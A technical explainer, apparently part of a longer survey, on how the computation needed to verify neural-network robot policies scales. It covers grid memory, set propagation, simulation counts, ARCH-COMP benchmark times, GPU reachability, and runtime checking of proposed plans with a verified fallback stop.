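Even with a trustworthy model, a proof is useful only if a computer can finish it. The amount of computation depends on the number of state variables, the horizon, and the sizes of the policy network and the initial set. Approaches differ in which of these factors affect them most.

| Approach | One more state variable | Longer horizon | Larger network | Larger initial set |
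|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set propagation, single set | modest extra work | more steps, and looser sets | modest extra work, looser bounds | looser bounds |
| Set propagation with splitting | multiplies the work if you split that variable | more pieces | more pieces | more pieces |
| Simulation, crude bound on the spread | multiplies the number of runs | exponentially more runs | slower runs | runs grow with the volume |
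| Simulation, contraction bound | modest extra work | longer runs | slower runs, and a harder bound to prove | few or no extra runs |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid | multiplies memory by the points per axis | more steps | slower evaluation at each grid point | no extra cost |

### Memory for a grid

With 101 points per axis and 8 bytes per value, a grid over n state variables takes up 8 × 101ⁿ bytes.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
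|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cart) | 101 | 808 bytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 GB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |
| 12 (a quadrotor) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^12 TB |

A laptop can hold the four-variable grid and a large server can hold the five-variable one. Using a coarser grid helps a little. With 31 points per axis, six variables need only 7.1 GB, but if the cart's grid ran from −2 to 2 metres, its spacing would grow from 4 to 13 centimetres. A finer grid needs more memory and more computation, because the usual solvers are stable only if the time step shrinks with the cells. Halving the spacing in six variables multiplies the memory by 64 and the computation by 128.

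Decomposition can avoid some of this memory use and computation when the robot's equations allow it. A thousandfold increase in memory and speed allows only about one and a half more state variables on a grid with 101 points per axis.

The size of the policy matters far less, because a grid solver evaluates the policy only once at each grid point. Three state variables require about a million evaluations, which would take a little over a day even at a tenth of a second each. In principle, a grid solver can therefore verify a very large network on a very simple robot, as long as the policy acts on the exact current state.

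### Cheap steps and expensive splits

In set propagation, a tool applies a linear map to a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions by multiplying an n × n matrix by each generator, which takes about n²p multiplications. With 12 state variables and 60 generators, each step takes 8,640 multiplications, and the zonotope takes up about 6 kilobytes. If the tool keeps the number of generators proportional to n, the work per step grows only as n³.

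Nonlinear dynamics cost more. A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to

(n + k)! / (n! k!)

coefficients. At degree 3 this is 84 for six variables, 455 for 12 and 67,525 for 72, and a Taylor model needs one such polynomial for each state variable. The growth is still polynomial in n as long as the degree stays fixed.

The time needed to bound the network also grows polynomially with the network's size. To bound one layer of a network with L layers of w neurons each, the backward method of α,β-CROWN propagates a w × w matrix back through all earlier layers, which takes about w³ multiplications for each one. Bounding every layer this way takes on the order of L²w³ multiplications, or a few million for three layers of 64 neurons.

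The resulting set may be too loose to prove anything. The tool can try to tighten it by dividing the ranges of m variables into k pieces each, but it must then propagate kᵐ sets. The exponent includes only the divided variables, so a robot with 12 state variables can still be manageable if the uncertainty is mostly in three of them.

A longer horizon also makes the sets looser. If a tool treats the cart's state and input as independent, the interval's width grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as wide as at the start. Computing 100 steps takes only five times as long as computing 20, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

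### How many simulations

For sensitivity analysis, suppose the initial set extends a distance r from its centre in each variable and a proof tolerates a final error of m. If the bound lets errors grow by a factor of e^(LT) over the horizon T, each ball can have a radius of only me^(−LT). Covering the initial set then takes about

((r/m) e^(LT))ⁿ

simulations. The horizon and the number of variables multiply each other in the exponent. With L = 1 and six variables, one more second multiplies the number of runs by e⁶, or about 403. Doubling the width of the initial set in all six variables multiplies it by 64.

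A contraction bound removes this growth, and the main expense is then proving the bound for a large network.

Random testing also avoids the exponential growth, but it gives only a statistical guarantee.

### Four tools and twelve benchmarks

These formulas describe how the amount of computation grows but don't give the practical limit. The best evidence on that limit comes from an annual "friendly competition" on closed loops with neural-network policies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use the kinds of enclosure described earlier. The fourth tool, immrax, propagates intervals or polytopes and can run on a graphics processor (GPU). All four propagate sets, so the competition doesn't compare them with sensitivity analysis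 or Hamilton-Jacobi solvers.

The table gives times in seconds for the main "reach" and reach-avoid tasks. "No proof" means the tool could not verify the property, and a dash means the developers reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh policy | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
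| TORA, sigmoid policy | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | no proof | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | 33.4 | 3,466 | no proof | – |

Navigation is the only full reach-avoid task here. A small robot must be in its goal region after six seconds and stay out of an obstacle the whole time. The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. TORA and the unicycle must only reach a goal.

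The two navigation policies have the same architecture and control the same robot, but they were trained differently. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a procedure that propagates whole sets of states through the network to update its weights. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the first policy as the second, and CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy is to verify unless you also know how it was trained.

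The number of state variables is also a poor predictor of verification time. CORA verified the quadrotor, with 12 variables, in less than a tenth of the time it needed for the ordinary navigation policy, with four. Only six of the quadrotor's variables are uncertain at the start. Its position and velocity variables can each vary by ±0.4, and the other six start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach still had to divide this initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers reduced the uncertainty to ±0.004, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume.

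### Where the tools failed

In the CartPole benchmark, a policy has to balance a pole and bring the cart close to the centre of its rail within eight seconds, then hold it there for two more. The system has four state variables, but the policy updates every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to follow 500 control steps. CROWN-Reach could not verify the benchmark. CORA took 227 seconds to verify it for a smaller initial set, which its developers had cut to 40 percent of the original width in each variable, or about 2.6 percent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose, which is consistent with how errors multiply in the cart example.

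No tool verified the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full initial set. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds, and the limit depends on its distance from the target. JuliaReach proved the property for half the range of starting velocities. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which makes it one of the larger networks in the competition, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit rather than to the network's size.

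The tools did better on simple "avoid" tasks. All four verified that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps its distance for five seconds, each in under four seconds of computing. They were also good at finding failures, which is much easier than enclosing all the good runs. For a model aircraft with 12 state variables, three tools took at most seven seconds to find a run that violates the specification, and each either enclosed that run rigorously or started from a concrete counterexample.

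### What changed between 2024 and 2026

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had the same benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools had essentially the same results in 2026, apart from speed. JuliaReach, whose developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries, improved the most.

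| JuliaReach benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, staying within bounds | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum | 40 min | 14 min |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |

Progress looks better over two years. In the 2024 round, CORA took 215 seconds to verify the quadrotor and could not verify the ordinary navigation policy (Manzanas Lopez, 2024). By 2026 it verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds and verified the navigation policy by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach's time for the quadrotor hardly changed.

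The organisers used the same hardware in all three rounds, so these times are comparable. But the server's specification lists no GPU, which CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use. The times also exclude the human effort of choosing settings, and CORA's developers tuned theirs for every benchmark.

Comparing immrax's times with those of the other tools also requires caution, because immrax assumes that the policy updates continuously, while the others verify a policy that holds each input until the next update. This difference can change whether a property holds. For example, the other three tools proved the single-pendulum property, but a simulated run under continuous feedback violates it. Sasaki and colleagues also report the attitude-control property as falsified by immrax in their results table but as verified by immrax in their text.

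The 2024 round also included GoTube, which gives a statistical guarantee. At 90 percent confidence, it accepted the quadrotor policy in 7.9 seconds, the ordinary navigation policy in 5.0 and CartPole in 39.9. The sound tools struggled most on these tasks, so a proof took much more computation than a statistical guarantee. However, a 10 percent chance of error is a lot to accept in exchange for that speed.

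### Many sets at once on a GPU

Splitting produces many independent problems, which suits a GPU. But Taylor models normally have polynomials of varying length, and a GPU works best on arrays of fixed size. Shen and Chou therefore restrict each polynomial to a linear part plus, optionally, products of the state variables with time. An n-variable set then needs on the order of n² numbers, rather than the n³ needed for a full quadratic model.

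All the tests ran on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. In the largest test, six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total fly in different directions while spring-like forces pull them towards the centre of the group. Computing reachable sets for two seconds of flight took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 variables. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by simulating 100,000 random starts. Random starts miss some reachable states, so the computed sets are probably closer to the true width than this ratio suggests.

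Handling 72 state variables is impressive, but the result doesn't show that a tool can verify a policy for a system that large. The test seems to cover only the dynamics, since Shen and Chou mention no neural policy when describing it. The uncertainty was also small, at 0.05 in position and velocity.

An arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table compares the computed range of the hand's position after one second of motion with the range found by sampling.

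| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 samples | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| One set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The GPU took about seven times as long to process 512 pieces as to process one, but the sets shrank by only 13 percent in one direction and 27 percent in the other. 512 pieces are enough to halve only nine of the 40 variables once. Parallel hardware reduces the time per piece, but the number of pieces still doubles with each additional variable halved.

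Shen and Chou also tested a quadrotor with a neural controller over longer horizons. At five times the original horizon, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42 percent of cases. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight pieces in total reduced this to 24 percent. Among the cases that stayed finite, the median volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume. Lengthening the horizon therefore seems harder for their method than adding state variables. Training the network to have small reachable sets also helped and reduced tracking accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the navigation benchmark.

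These times don't show whether the GPU tool is faster than CORA or JuliaReach, because the hardware, robots and initial sets all differ. A fair comparison would require running the GPU tool on the competition's benchmarks.

### How far this is from present robot policies

The competition's networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor's policy has roughly 9,300 parameters (weights and biases). Many recent robots use vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and commonly have billions of parameters. A policy with three billion parameters would be more than 300,000 times as large as the quadrotor's.

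The competition's policies are not only smaller than policies that take camera images but also have far fewer inputs. They have at most 12, while one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. When a policy takes images, a proof about the closed loop also requires a model of how the pixels change as the robot moves.

Most of these policies use transformers, which add two further problems. Their attention layers multiply computed quantities together, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain numbers as well as activation functions. Many transformers also take a history of observations as input, and that history becomes part of the state. If the cart's policy used the last ten positions, the state would have ten variables instead of one, which is already too many for a grid.

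A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action by applying a network repeatedly. If it used ten passes per action, 50 actions would require 500 passes, as many as in the CartPole benchmark. The proof also has to cover the noise, which is another input. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof must either truncate it at some value or give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one.

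The closed-loop proofs in the 12 benchmarks all concern small feedforward networks. None of the benchmarks has a transformer, a diffusion policy or a vision-language-action policy in the loop. Tools can handle larger architectures when they analyse a network by itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate contest for this, with 25 benchmarks. Two of the tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, support transformers. But a typical problem in that contest is whether a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to one image. The network's output doesn't affect its next input, so errors can't build up around a loop.

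### From a fact about the network to a proof about the robot

A proof about the network alone can still be useful if a further argument connects it to the robot's motion. Suppose a verifier shows that the cart's policy outputs at most −0.3 everywhere in [0.3, 1.2]. With a disturbance of at most 0.1, the cart then moves left at 0.2 metres per second or faster until it reaches the goal. It has at most 0.9 metres to cover, so it arrives within 4.5 seconds. This proves that the cart reaches the goal, but not that it meets the two-second deadline.

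If we divide [0.3, 1.2] into eight equal pieces and bound the policy's output on each, the upper bound on the arrival time falls to 1.96 seconds, which is enough. This proof never propagates a set through time, so the enclosure can't grow from one time step to the next.

The argument is easy for the cart because it can approach its goal from only one direction. In general, the argument needs a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that decreases along every run. For a complicated robot, this function may be a neural network. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new version of α,β-CROWN cut the running time for problems of this kind by more than half. Checking such a function seems a promising way to use network verifiers on closed loops, but it still requires a suitable function and a model of the motion.

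### Checking each plan instead of the policy

There is also a way to avoid the policy's size altogether. The robot can let any policy propose a short plan, verify only that plan, and keep a verified stop in reserve. The procedure is:

1. The policy proposes a motion for the next second or so, and the planner adds a stopping manoeuvre at the end.
2. The verifier computes the reachable set for the motion and the stop together, including tracking error and disturbances.
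3. If this set misses every obstacle, the robot accepts the plan.
4. If not, or if the verifier runs out of time, the robot continues with its last accepted plan, which ends in a stop.

The robot always has a verified way to stop, so it never has to execute a plan that fails verification. If it starts with a verified plan and the stopped state is safe, it satisfies the "avoid" property for as long as the model is correct. Verification doesn't analyze the policy's internals, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on whether the policy has a thousand parameters or ten billion. The horizon is also short, and the initial set contains only the states the robot might currently be in.

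Wan and colleagues list reachability-based trajectory design (RTD) and ARMOUR as checks of this kind. RTD does much of its computation in advance. It describes possible plans by a few parameters, such as speed and turning rate, and computes where the robot could go for each choice. At run time, it only has to exclude the choices whose reachable set touches an obstacle. ARMOUR applies the idea to robot arms. Fail-safe planning for automated vehicles works similarly, with an emergency manoeuvre as the fallback.

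Suppose a large, unverified policy proposes a constant input to the cart for the next half second, and the reserve is the verified policy −x. From position 1.0, an input of 0.8 would take the cart to between 1.35 and 1.45, short of the forbidden region at 1.5, so the robot can accept it. From 1.4, the same input could take the cart as far as 1.85, so the verifier rejects it and −x moves the cart back to the left.

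The check guarantees "avoid", but "reach" still depends on the planner. Suppose the large policy always proposes an input of zero. From 1.0, the cart drifts by at most 0.05 metres in each half second, and every plan passes the check. After two seconds the cart is still between 0.8 and 1.2, well outside its goal, so it has failed "reach". A policy could also keep pushing the cart towards the forbidden region, so that the reserve has to push it back each time and neither makes progress.

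A stricter check can recover the "reach" guarantee if the reserve policy can do the whole task. From a positive position with s seconds left, the policy −x is certain to arrive in time if the cart is no further out than 0.1 + 0.2eˢ. With 1.5 seconds left, this limit is about 0.996. An input of zero from 1.0 could leave the cart at 1.05, so the stricter check would reject it and hand over to −x while there is still time. But then the guarantee comes from the reserve policy, and people mostly use large policies for tasks that no small, verified policy can do. For those tasks, no such reserve policy is available.

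The check also has to be fast. Shen and Chou's planner computes reachable sets for many candidate motions and runs about ten times a second on a real robot arm, or five times when it also refines the best candidate. However, it penalizes motions with unsafe reachable sets but doesn't forbid them. The guarantee described here would also require a strict acceptance test and a verified reserve.

Stopping isn't always safe. A drone can't switch off in the air, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. In crowded surroundings, the verifier may reject nearly every plan, leaving the robot standing still most of the time.

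### A result that would show the limit has moved

Faster times on the current benchmarks would not show that tools can verify larger policies. JuliaReach became two to three and a half times faster on several benchmarks in 2026 without verifying more of them. Verifying CartPole for its full initial set would be evidence of progress on long sequences of control steps, and verifying spacecraft docking would be evidence of progress on nonlinear specifications, but both would give little evidence of how large a network tools can verify.

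A better test would keep the quadrotor, its initial set, its specification and the server fixed, and change only the policy. With three hidden layers of 700 neurons instead of 64, the policy would have about a million parameters, roughly a hundred times the current number. If a tool verified it within the hour that CROWN-Reach takes on the current policy, the size limit would clearly have risen. The policy should come from ordinary training, with a robustly trained one of the same size as a second case. If only the robust policy passed, the higher limit would help designers who can choose how to train a policy, but not someone who has to verify a finished one.

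Sasaki and colleagues also want future rounds to include larger networks. A small transformer that reads the quadrotor's last ten states would be a useful addition, because it would test attention and memory inside a closed loop without the difficulty of modelling camera images.
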